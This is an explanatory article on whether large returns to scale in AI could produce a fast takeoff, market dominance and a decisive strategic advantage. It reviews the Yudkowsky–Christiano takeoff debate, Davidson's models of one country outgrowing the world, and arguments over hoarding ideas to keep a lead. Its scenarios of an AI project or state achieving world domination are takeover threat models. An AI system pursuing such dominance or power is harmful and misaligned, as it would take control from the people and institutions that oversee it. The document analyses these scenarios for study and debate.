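# Very large returns to scale in AI: fast takeoff, market dominance and the turn from economic competition to power politics

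## What the argument says and the terms it uses

Returns to scale describe how output changes when all the inputs to production grow in the same proportion. Returns are increasing when doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. Economists use the concept to explain why a few large firms supply some markets and thousands of small firms supply others. The concept is also the starting point of an argument about who will control artificial intelligence (AI) and whether markets or governments will decide that.

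The argument is a chain of four claims:

1. Returns to scale in AI are very large.
2. Rivals therefore cannot keep up with the leader.
3. AI development then speeds up sharply.
4. The contest passes from firms and prices to states and coercion.

Each claim could be false even if the earlier ones are true. Returns to scale could be very large, yet rivals could keep up by copying the leader's methods or raising as much money. A leader could also be impossible to catch in an industry that grows at an ordinary pace. A city's water company, for example, has no serious rival because a second network of pipes would be wasteful, but nobody expects its growth to accelerate. And a dominant firm in a fast-growing industry might go on selling its product under ordinary law, with no government resorting to force. All four claims together are therefore less likely to be true than any one of them. If each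 had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be a 24 percent chance that all four were true.

The later claims can also be true without the earlier ones. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that diagrams disagreements about AI risk as linked hypotheses, allows that AI progress could accelerate uniformly without any project pulling ahead. A government might also seize an AI company for military reasons, whatever the company's costs are.

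### Static and dynamic returns

Suppose an AI company spends $100 on chips, power and staff and produces 100 units of service at $1 each. It then doubles every input and spends $200. If output rises to 200 units, returns to scale are constant. If output rises only to 160, returns are decreasing and each unit now costs $1.25. If it rises to 250, returns are increasing and the unit cost falls to 80 cents.

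That 20-cent saving is a static economy of scale, which means that the large firm can produce more cheaply today. A rival that raises $200 can have the same costs if customers want enough of the service to keep two large firms busy. If they want only 250 units in all, one firm can serve them more cheaply than two, and the market is a natural monopoly. Either way, the saving alone does not make the large firm improve faster than the small one.

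With dynamic returns, by contrast, a lead today raises the leader's later growth. If a leader with 110 units of capability and a follower with 100 both grow by 10 percent a year, the leader stays 10 percent ahead. If the leader's extra size lifts its growth to 11 percent, after a year it has 122.1 units to the follower's 110 and is 11 percent ahead. The larger gap then raises the leader's growth again. When growth rates keep rising with size in this way, growth is superexponential. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* examines this case for whole economies.

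The claim that rivals cannot keep up holds only if returns are dynamic, or if static returns are so large that nobody can afford to enter. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, Sytsma (2026) frames the question as whether an early lead is self-limiting or self-reinforcing. The title is his term for an economy in which feedback keeps widening the gap between the leader and its rivals.

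### Where the returns could come from

Fixed costs are the most familiar source of returns to scale. A developer pays to train a model once, however many customers use it. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) found significant economies of scale in the market for large AI models. They also found economies of scope, which arise when one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms can. But they described competition among the leading developers as fierce, so their findings at the time gave some support to the claim about returns and little to the claim about rivals.

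High costs keep newcomers out. *Capital and industry* puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data-centre campus due for completion in 2026 at about $45 billion, and the construction time at one to two years. If a small company finds a better algorithm, the companies that already own such campuses have time to copy it and run it at a scale the inventor cannot match. This protects the incumbents as a group but gives none of them a lead over the others.

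Learning from use is a second possible source of returns to scale. Using a system generates data about where it succeeds and fails, the developer improves the system with those data, and the better system attracts more use. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel and finds in his model that it can widen the gap between a leader and a follower even if AI never improves itself. The returns are dynamic because the firm with more users today learns faster.

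Research feedback means AI systems doing AI research, so that better systems help develop still better ones faster. A developer with the best system would then also have the best automated researchers. Of all the sources of returns to scale, this one most directly affects the speed of AI progress, because better AI is both the output of the process and its main input.

Cheaper coordination is the least familiar source of returns to scale. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, a short forum post, observes that companies tend to stop growing at a certain size because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Employees have aims of their own, and managers must monitor and persuade them. If every worker were an AI system aligned with the chief executive, most of those costs would disappear and the company could grow much larger. The post even suggests that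 an economy might produce the most if copies of one system ran all of it. This goes well beyond the premise, because copies that share a goal would still have to find out what is happening in millions of places and pass it on, and they may all make the same mistake.

### AGI and takeoff

AGI, the abbreviation in the post's title, stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do essentially all the economically valuable work that people do. Takeoff is the period in which AI's effects go from modest to transformative, and it is fast if it takes months or a few years. The French AI-safety centre CeSIA, in its textbook chapter *Takeoff*, distinguishes the speed of takeoff from timelines, which are about when advanced AI will arrive. Whether someone expects AGI in three years or thirty, they can expect either a fast or a slow takeoff.

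The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he reasoned that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) framed this as a question about returns on investment, asking how much further improvement each improvement makes possible when an AI system uses its intelligence to improve AI.

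He borrowed the letter k from nuclear physics, where it stands for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor produces. The reaction grows if k is above one and dies out if it is below one. In the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. The level would have doubled every tenth of a second if the neutrons that fission releases immediately had been enough on their own to make k 1.0006. The pace of growth therefore depends on the delay before reinvestment as well as on the size of the return. This delay is short for an AI system that can improve its own software and long for one that needs new chip factories.

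Yudkowsky sketched three cases:

- With k below one, progress fizzles. He supposed that an amount of work w yields an improvement of only log(w), which the system then adds to its next round of work. With w at 1,000 and logarithms to base ten, successive rounds yield 3, then 3.0013, then 3.0013 again. Reinvestment achieves almost nothing.
- With k slightly above one, AI contributes a growing share of an economy that speeds up gradually. No single system matters much beside the rest of the world. Yudkowsky associated this view with the economist Robin Hanson, who nonetheless expected the world economy to end up doubling in somewhere between a month and a year.
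- With k far above one and little delay, a single system improves itself far past human ability before anyone else can respond.

Yudkowsky favoured the explosive case. He argued that human evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence do not seem to become exponentially harder. He also argued that people have never been able to use what they discovered to get larger or faster brains, as an AI system could. He called his summary of the evolutionary evidence "incredibly oversimplified" and said that nobody understood cognitive algorithms well enough to calculate k, which his paper does not measure.

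The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the debate much of its vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He described takeoff as the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI vastly beyond humanity's combined intellect, and classified it by how long it takes. AI Impacts, a research group, lists his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). A two-year takeoff is therefore moderate on Bostrom's scale, although it would be fast compared with any earlier economic change.

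Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, proposed a test based on output instead. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent, the rate Christiano took as normal, doubling takes about 23 years, so even his "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any past growth in world output. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, which collects about a dozen rival definitions, points out a third possibility, that output never doubles within a single year.

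Christiano expected a slow takeoff. He argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself, so somebody will build slightly worse AGI first. That system would already add nearly as much to economic growth and military strength as AGI would. On his view, by the time a project builds AGI, AI will have spread through the economy and sped up its growth, and many other systems will be almost as good as the new one.

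Yudkowsky replied in *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), an annotated chat log. He agreed that powerful AI would have precursors but denied that they need have much effect. For example, the Chicago reactor was nearly able to sustain a reaction an hour before it first did so, but it produced no useful power at that point. Chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of what makes a human brain work but far less than 10 percent of the human effect on the world. He thought regulation widens the gap between what AI can do and its effect on the world, since an AI system that designs a vaccine in an hour saves little time when approval takes months. He expected world output to stay on trend until a sufficiently capable system abruptly broke the trend.

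Christiano had anticipated the comparison with chimpanzees. He argued that evolution never selected apes for building reactors, whereas developers will optimise AI for usefulness at every stage, so the intermediate systems will be useful. Yudkowsky thought Christiano was assuming smooth progress without deriving it from anything. In his view, evolution had shown that a small change of design can open up a very wide range of abilities, and AI developers might come across such a change too. They disagreed about how an AI system's effect on the world grows as the system nears completion, which neither had measured. Neither was certain, and according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

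Christiano's test can also classify a takeoff as fast when the technology develops slowly, a weakness that matters to both of them. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually but is too small a part of the economy to affect total output until shortly before it transforms everything.

The speed of takeoff also does not determine whether one project dominates. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* interprets both Yudkowsky and Christiano as expecting an intelligence explosion, but only Yudkowsky as expecting one or a few projects to hold the resulting capability. Hanson expects no such explosion, but he does expect the economy to double every few weeks or months, with capability widely spread.

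### Decisive strategic advantage and power politics

Bostrom calls the extreme form of dominance a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). An actor has one when its advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", according to his definition as quoted in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. Such an actor might still not take over the world, because it may be too cautious or scrupulous to try, or may try and fail. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, adds that the threshold depends on what everyone else has, and that dominating the world may take far more power than threatening to destroy it.

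Power politics is rivalry settled by coercion, threat or state control instead of by price and product. It does not require anyone to hold a decisive strategic advantage, and a company with a large lead may be its target. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter about such advantages, Christiano argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still account for only a modest fraction of world output if it became 10,000 times as productive. He thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets seized by force than to start seizing other people's. Another commenter objected that a project would only need to outproduce the armed forces that could stop it, not the whole world. Christiano accepted that a very fast jump in capability could give a project a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it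 surprised everyone. On his view, then, the danger from a company depends heavily on the speed of takeoff.

Several writers expect states, which already have armies, to take over the contest. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* suggests that some countries will nationalise their productive resources and put them under one AI system to outcompete countries that do not. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in the Situational Awareness series on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), claims that the leader's military edge would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. The essay concedes that nobody knows the limits of the science or the frictions that could slow it.

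*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the same premise to warn against a race to build superintelligence. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and if states act rationally to survive, then a race raises the risk of war between great powers, because a state that expects its rival to gain that advantage has a reason to stop the rival before it wins. The same expectation is what gives states a reason to race.

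## Growth models in which a larger economy pulls away

A country might gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone if its economy grew to dwarf every other. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, explored this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, published in August 2025. He called the post speculative and left aside whether other countries would intervene by force. He concluded that the country leading in AI, whether the United States or China, could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop others copying its technology.

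### How hyperbolic growth widens a gap

Modern economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling their output about every 30 years. The US economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and at equal growth rates it would still be eight times as large in a century.

Growth is hyperbolic when the percentage rate is itself proportional to the size of the economy. If Y is output and k is a constant, output grows at a rate of k·Y a year and follows the equation Davidson used for his charts:

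Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

Here Y0 is initial output and t is the number of years since the start. If two economies have initial outputs of 2 and 1, and k is 0.02, the larger one starts out growing at 4 percent a year and the smaller one at 2 percent.

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4% | 1 | 2% | 2 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 6.7% | 1.25 | 2.5% | 2.7 |
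| 20 | 10 | 20% | 1.67 | 3.3% | 6 |
| 24 | 50 | 100% | 1.92 | 3.8% | 26 |

By year 24 the larger economy produces 96 percent of the total, up from 67 percent. Yet the smaller economy is on the same path, always 25 years behind. The ratio between them rises because the larger economy's output grows by an ever larger factor over those 25 years. In a similar illustration from Davidson, a country whose output is 50 percent larger than its rival's is 14 years ahead if both grow at 3 percent. If output later doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large. His argument therefore depends on growth becoming very fast, which he thought plausible because at the limits of technology both computing and physical infrastructure might double in weeks.

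The equation breaks down before year 25, when the denominator reaches zero and the larger economy's output becomes infinite. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before (12.5 years, then 6.25, then about 3), so infinitely many doublings would fit into 25 years. A real economy would run into construction times, shortages of energy and materials, or the limits of what technology can do. At best, the equation describes a period of acceleration that ends at some ceiling.

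The ceiling also lets the follower catch up. Suppose that no economy in the example can produce more than 50 units. The larger one reaches that limit in year 24 and stops growing, and the smaller one reaches it in year 49. Hyperbolic growth on its own therefore gives the leader a very large but temporary advantage.

### Why AGI might make growth accelerate

Davidson's reasons for expecting acceleration come from an older report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), on whether world output might grow by more than 30 percent a year before 2100. Growth models usually treat output as the product of capital (machines and buildings), labour and technology. If a country doubles its workers and machines, it can produce about twice as much with the same technology. If its technology also improves, output more than doubles, so returns to the three inputs together are increasing.

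Increasing returns speed up growth only if higher output leads to more of all three inputs. For most of history it did, because more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. In the estimates Davidson used, growth in world output first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. But in the late nineteenth century people in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose, so extra output no longer produced extra workers. Since then, output per person in the leading economies has grown at a fairly steady 2 percent a year.

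AGI could restore the link between output and the size of the workforce. Output would go into chips and robots that do the work of people, and these would produce more output and more research. The economy could then expand its workforce as fast as it could build machines.

Whether this makes growth accelerate depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose that machines can do all the work, and that doubling them raises output by only 60 percent if technology stays the same, because land and energy are limited. Suppose also that doubling research effort improves technology by 25 percent. Doubling both machines and research effort then multiplies output by 1.6 × 1.25 = 2, so returns are constant and growth stays exponential. Slightly better returns would make growth hyperbolic, and slightly worse ones would make it slow down.

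These numbers are close to the minimum in one of the papers criticised by *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank. The essay objects that such forecasts rest on a "knife edge". Defenders reply that the forecasts have a comfortable margin. If robots can build robots and do every other job, then doubling them should nearly double output even without better technology, and a modest gain from research would make output more than double.

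Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, built a newer model with several research sectors. They found that growth explodes if two feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In the first, progress in each research sector raises productivity in the others. In the second, higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, AI took over all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and output headed for infinity within six years. The result follows from the strength they assigned to the loops, and nobody has yet observed an economy in which AI does all the software research.

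### Why most economists expect much less

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists and several other groups between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year in the late 2040s. The economists on average saw a 14 percent chance that AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. If it did, the median economist expected 3.5 percent growth in the late 2040s, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent, and the median specialist from AI companies and policy institutes expected 5.3 percent.

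Growth at these rates would open a relatively small gap between two economies. A 14-year lead makes one economy 1.5 times as large as the other at 3 percent growth, 1.6 times at 3.5 percent and about twice at 5.3 percent. At 30 percent, the same lead would make it almost 40 times as large.

The forecasts do not test Davidson's premise exactly, though. Karger and colleagues told respondents that regulation or slow integration might delay the use of AI even when it could do the work, whereas Davidson assumes that AI and robots are already doing it. They also found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Economists thus have no settled view on this question, which Davidson's argument depends on.

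The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that technologies spread slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity. The economists also cited shortages of energy and chips and the time it takes to build data centres. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none has done so before, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same survey.

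Another reason is that tasks that people cannot yet automate hold back production. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links. In a simple version of their formula, an economy needs two tasks, and its output is 1/(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the amounts of each task that get done. With 2 of each, output is 1. If machines raise a from 2 to 20, output rises only to about 1.8. Even an infinite amount of a would raise output only to 2, because b has not changed.

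Jones and Tonetti calibrated a fuller model to US data since 1950 and let automation speed up research as well as production. When AI continued the historical pattern, growth reached only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. When the whole economy automated as fast as the computer industry has, income became infinite around 2060, but only after the last weak links were gone. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the pace of automation, and the data on that pace are weak. They estimated which tasks firms had automated in each year by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and called this measurement "heroic" and their numbers preliminary.

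Research also has weak links. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers can invert matrices very quickly but people must still decide which matrix to invert. In his view, growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of such links. Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The two sides largely agree on the mechanism but differ on how long the last tasks will take to automate. AGI, by definition, can do all the work that people do, so with AGI the remaining bottlenecks must be things other than human labour.

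The economist Benjamin Jones described several of these when he reviewed Davidson's 2021 report. Adding self-driving cars to a city does not get anyone across town faster, and may slow them down. An AI scientist that needs a larger particle collider to test its theories has to wait for someone to build it. Jones considered 30 percent growth very unlikely. By his rough estimate, it would make people a thousand times richer in 25 years, whereas income per person in the United States today is about 100 times the level needed to avoid starvation. Firms would have to replace most of their equipment within a few years, and owners and workers who stood to lose would try to stop them.

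Davidson answered that much of the increase might need no new kinds of infrastructure. Average world income was about $10,000 a year, while some people already consumed more than $1 million in goods and services. If AI let everyone live like them, output per person would rise a hundredfold, which takes about 18 years at 30 percent growth. Once an AI system became an expert doctor, lawyer or teacher, people could run as many copies as they wanted. He conceded that such services would count for less in total output as they became abundant. His answer is more convincing for advice and teaching than for large houses and air travel, which take land, materials and energy.

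Diminishing returns to research are a separate worry. The Foundation for American Innovation cites a study by Bloom and colleagues, which found that US research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort in that time to keep growth steady. Models of explosive growth already allow for this, since the 25 percent gain in the example above comes from the same study. But the Foundation also claims that the gain would shrink towards zero once AI researchers became abundant. It further argues that increasing returns in one firm or industry do not add up to increasing returns for a whole economy. A pizzeria may become more productive as it makes more pizza, but customers eventually want hamburgers, and its experience with pizza is of little use in making them.

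These doubts make acceleration uncertain but don't rule it out. In the rest of his argument, Davidson assumes that it happens and asks whether one country could then pull away.

### Trade and the half-of-output threshold

In his equation, each country grows only from its own resources. But countries trade, and a trading country's growth depends on the size of its whole bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country gained access to AGI at once and the United States then refused to trade, the other three quarters of the world economy could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A single country or bloc can outgrow everyone else only if it starts with more than half of world output. It could then stop trading and still outgrow the rest, or insist on terms that kept its share growing.

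Davidson doubted that the United States could use trade to raise its share of the world economy from a quarter to a half. With only a quarter, it would lose ground if it walked away from a deal, so it could not demand much. The obvious bargain would leave everyone's share unchanged. He noted that a century of trade had not given the United States a majority share.

In his scenario, a country with a lead in AI comes to produce most of the world's output. He draws an analogy with industrial Britain, whose share of world output rose from about 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. The United States now produces one unit of output for every three produced elsewhere. If its output grew eightfold relative to the rest, the ratio would be eight to three, and its share would be about 70 percent. The same relative growth would raise China's share from about a fifth to two thirds.

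The analogy shows that such a rise has happened once, but it took four centuries and began from a much lower starting point. A country that produces 1 percent of world output can grow quickly by selling to the other 99 percent, but one that already produces a quarter has fewer customers relative to its size.

A group of allies could reach the threshold sooner. Davidson puts the shares at roughly 25 percent for the United States, 15 for the European Union, 4 for Japan, 3 for the United Kingdom, 2 for Canada and 1.5 for Australia. These add up to 50.5 percent, so the group would fall short of a majority if only Canada stayed out.

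The threshold also depends on every economy having the same k, meaning that each turns output into further growth equally well. A country with a quarter of world output would grow faster than the rest combined if its k were more than three times theirs. Better AI might give a country that advantage, at least until others copied it.

### Doing without foreign suppliers

A country that produces most of the world's output can still depend on other countries. Output in the equation is a single quantity, but actual growth requires many specific goods, and no country makes them all. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. If the United States cut itself off, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could build more of these machines.

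Davidson accepted that this would be expensive but thought a leader might do it anyway. Suppose the United States has more than half of world output and suddenly stops trading, and every country's output falls to a third of its former level. The American share is unchanged, so the United States is still on course to outgrow the others. It could also decouple gradually, so that its output grew more slowly for a while but never fell. Or it could threaten to stop trading and negotiate a deal that spared every country the loss and still left the United States growing faster. If output was doubling every year, or eventually every week, growth would soon make up for any loss.

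The first of these cases works only if the damage is about equal on both sides. Suppose the leader has 60 percent of world output and loses two thirds of it, while the others lose half of theirs. Each side is left with 20 percent of the original world output, and the leader no longer has a majority. The side that depends more on foreign suppliers would suffer more, and that might well be the leader if it had specialised in AI and imported its equipment.

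Suppliers could also bargain. In the discussion after his post, Davidson observed that a company like ASML could hold out for a large share of the profits, because it could wait a few months and sell to the follower instead. The leader might get the machines and still fail to pull away, because much of the gain would go to foreign companies and the governments that tax them.

### The danger of setting a precedent

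The members of a winning bloc would have reason to fear one another. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. Fifty-one of them trade only among themselves and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. If the process continued, 14 people would exclude 12, then 8 would exclude 6, and so on until only two were left. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first 51, because most of them would later be excluded.

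Davidson found this objection interesting but thought it could fail in several ways. Some people take such risks anyway, as coup plotters do. AI might let a bloc's members bind themselves never to split. A shared ideology such as democracy could hold the bloc together if no smaller group within it had a comparable cause to unite around. If the bloc was a single country, its government could stop half the economy from breaking away.

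He found the replies about ideology and government the most convincing. The reply about government applies only to one country acting alone, and it assumes that the government keeps control of whoever owns the AI systems. An alliance would have to rely on the other replies, and a shared ideology may protect it less when leaving could give members control of most of the world's output. If these replies are right, the largest and loosest coalition is also the most exposed to the problem, although it can most easily reach half of world output.

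### Unclaimed resources in space

Davidson expected that even a country far ahead in technology would eventually reach the limits of what technology can do, and that others would then catch up. His second argument does not depend on superexponential growth. It concerns resources that nobody owns yet, the most important of which is solar energy. Less than a billionth of the Sun's output reaches the Earth, so an economy that captured the rest might grow about a billionfold if it did not run out of materials first.

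Taking these resources could make a temporary lead permanent. In the two-economy example, the larger country has 96 percent of output in year 24, but the smaller one catches up in year 49. Suppose instead that in year 24 the two divide the solar system's energy in proportion to their output. The larger country then keeps its 96 percent share of output, because it owns 96 percent of the resource that limits all later growth. The smaller one cannot catch up even if it learns to use its 4 percent equally well.

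The same scramble could create dominance only if the leading country took a larger share of the energy than it already had of world output. A country with 60 percent of world output that took 60 percent of the energy would be no more dominant than before. The leader could perhaps take more if the first to arrive could occupy the best positions or keep others out. Davidson thought this plausible but did not try to settle it. Other countries might resist if they saw that the leader was about to become unassailable, unless it could credibly promise to respect their sovereignty. To make its lead last, the leader would also have to develop the means of capturing energy in space while it was still far ahead.

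### A small country with a head start

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly take over AI research, thought Davidson had overstated what a country would need to outgrow the world. He argued in the comments on the post that China, or perhaps even Israel, could do it with a six-month lead at the right moment if nobody attacked or blockaded it. He reasoned that if technology was advancing at 100 times its normal pace, six months would be worth about 50 years of ordinary progress.

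On this view, a small country could keep trading, selling medicines, films and software to the rest of the world and spending the income on raw materials and labour. It would use these to build advanced robots and factories that it kept for itself. It would overtake the others once it held more than half of world output, weighted by how useful that output was for further growth. This weighting lowers the share of output it would need to start with, because much of today's output, such as restaurant meals, would do little to build a robot economy.

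Kokotajlo conceded that if Israel had 5 percent of the world's computing power and the United States had over ten times as much, the United States would catch up quickly. He therefore had to assume in his example that Israel already had superintelligence while the United States was still six months away, which he called unlikely. He also conceded that the small country would eventually have to conquer territory or expand into space, since otherwise the rest of the world would catch up.

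Davidson agreed that a country could outgrow the world if it acquired more than half of all physical capital, valued by its usefulness to the new economy, within six months of the end of rapid progress in AI software. He doubted that it could build that much so quickly. A country that starts with 1 percent of the world's capital must multiply it about a hundredfold to match everyone else, which means doubling it every four weeks for six months. Davidson had estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI. At that rate the country's capital would grow by only about 40 percent in six months. He granted that AI well beyond AGI might shorten the doubling time, and that robots might be better if AGI arrived later.

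He also asked why the gains should stay inside one small country. An AI company based in Israel would find many more customers and suppliers abroad than at home, so foreign firms would share in the growth unless the state and the company acted as one. Kokotajlo had assumed that the two would cooperate closely, though he thought the company might succeed even if they didn't.

They disagreed most about the speed of industrial growth. Kokotajlo put the chance that superintelligent systems could design and build nanotechnology (molecular-scale machines) in under three months at between 5 and 50 percent. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5 percent. He still thought it plausible that the US would outgrow the world if it had a lead, but he was less certain of this than Kokotajlo.

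## Whether a leader can keep its lead private

A country or company can pull away from its rivals only while they cannot copy what it knows. Davidson found copying the most convincing objection to his own argument that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. A leader can resist copying by hoarding, which means using an innovation itself instead of selling or publishing it. In 2019, Kokotajlo and Christiano began a debate about whether a leader could afford to give up the income from sales.

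### How short a lead might be enough

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's forecast that the future will be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", but still saw at least a 30 percent chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. People who cited the forecast usually concluded that no single project would dominate, because many projects would advance together, trading with and stealing from one another.

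Kokotajlo began with military history. He claimed that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest state would have had an advantage of at least 400 Elo points over the entire world of 30 years earlier, enough for a chess player to win about 90 percent of the time. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, and technology starts to advance 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of three years to about four months should be enough.

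He called this an argument by analogy and said he was no historian. One commenter objected that if the Germany of 1939 had invaded the Europe of 1910, its tanks would have run out of fuel, because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied them. The commenter added that the United States had weapons about 30 years ahead of its opponents' when it invaded Afghanistan, and still lost politically. Another noted that the 30-year figure comes from great powers. A project that spends $1 billion a year has about 1/100,000 of the world's income, so it would have to double about 17 times to match the world. Kokotajlo replied that income is a poor guide, since Cortés had an even smaller share of Mexico's resources when he landed. Still, the objection about size considerably weakens the argument for companies, which start out much smaller than any great power.

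Kokotajlo used a toy model to explain how a project could get so far ahead. Each project makes discoveries and either publishes or hoards them, and it can use its own hoard plus everything public. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has hoarded 100, and ten rivals have hoarded 50 each. The rivals together have five times as many private ideas as the leader, but each rival can use only 1,050 ideas, while the leader can use 1,100. A project can therefore lead by having a larger hoard than any single rival, even if the rest of the world combined makes more discoveries.

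A leader can lose its private ideas through leaks, spying and sales. Kokotajlo doubted that leaks and successful spying would become 10 to 100 times as frequent, because people and institutions would be much the same as they are now. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, and still took four more years to build its own. He also thought that investors would remain patient. The AI company DeepMind was then losing about $1 billion a year, and its parent company covered the losses. England failed to stop its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but he thought it was much harder to keep secrets within a whole economy than within one company.

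In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading AI companies stop publishing, and the leader is a year ahead of the next company. Leaks and sales cut its lead to six months, but progress is by then so fast that six months may still be enough. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as before, six months is worth 5 to 50 years at the old pace. Kokotajlo put it at 15 to 150 years, which requires progress 30 to 300 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. If progress is only ten times as fast, a six-month lead is worth five years, far short of the 30 he thought sufficient.

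### What a project gives up by not selling

Christiano replied in the comments that companies let others use their inventions because the payments fund further inventions. A project that refuses to sell has less to spend than competitors that do, and falls behind them. It also has to buy chips, energy, data and other companies' private technology. In 2019, AI projects lost little by not trading because they had little of value to sell. Christiano expected that once they had very valuable technology, those that traded would advance much faster than those that didn't.

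Suppose two projects each start with a research budget of $1 billion a year. One sells its technology, and its budget doubles every year. The other keeps its technology to itself, gets $1 billion a year from a backer, and does twice as much research per dollar because of its private ideas. After a year the two do equal amounts of research. After three years the seller has a budget of $8 billion and does four times as much research as the other project.

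Kokotajlo answered that this happens only in the long run, and that wealthy backers can support a project for several years. But the long run arrives sooner when growth is rapid. Another commenter, Wei Dai, guessed that if AI made the economy grow that fast, at least a tenth of world output would go into AI research, and even Google could not keep up without earning money from its research. Kokotajlo came to accept that someone rich enough to fund the leading project one year might be relatively poor the next. He suggested that a government could solve this by taxing the growing economy and giving the money to a project that kept all its ideas secret, so that the project's budget grew without any sales.

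Christiano also questioned the point of hoarding ideas, since a project whose private ideas made it far more productive than everyone else could take over the world simply by selling its products. Kokotajlo doubted this, because a company that grew so large would attract attention, and someone would nationalise, tax or copy it.

Wei Dai proposed that a company could sell the use of its technology without revealing how it works, as Google already does with its search algorithms. Kokotajlo agreed that companies would do this wherever they could. If this works, the leader no longer has to choose between revenue and secrecy, which greatly weakens Christiano's objection about money.

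However, services reveal something about the methods behind them. Davidson notes in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* that people who buy access to an AI model can train their own models on its outputs. Even an announcement can help rivals. When OpenAI presented o1, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer a question. Davidson thinks this alone made similar systems much easier to build.

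A company could protect itself further by keeping its best system for its own research and selling only the second best, as Kokotajlo expected in his later discussion with Davidson. Customers will leave unless the second-best system is better than anything rivals sell, so a company with a small lead can hold back very little.

### Leads in ideas and leads in years

Kokotajlo later wrote, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, that he had confused the number of ideas by which a project leads with the time its rivals would need to catch up. He said that none of his critics had noticed the mistake.

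If every project keeps all its ideas private and makes discoveries in proportion to the ideas it already has, the leader's advantage in ideas keeps growing, but its advantage in years stays the same. Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them increases, but the second car is always three seconds behind. The smaller economy in the hyperbolic growth example stayed 25 years behind for the same reason.

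A constant lead in years would have been enough for Kokotajlo's original argument. If a project stays three years ahead while progress becomes ten times as fast, its lead becomes worth 30 years at the old pace. But in practice a project takes many of its ideas from public research. Kokotajlo supposed that the leader finds 10 percent of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90 percent from public research. Most of the leader's acceleration then comes from research that also speeds up its rivals. Its technological lead still grows slightly, but its lead in years shrinks greatly.

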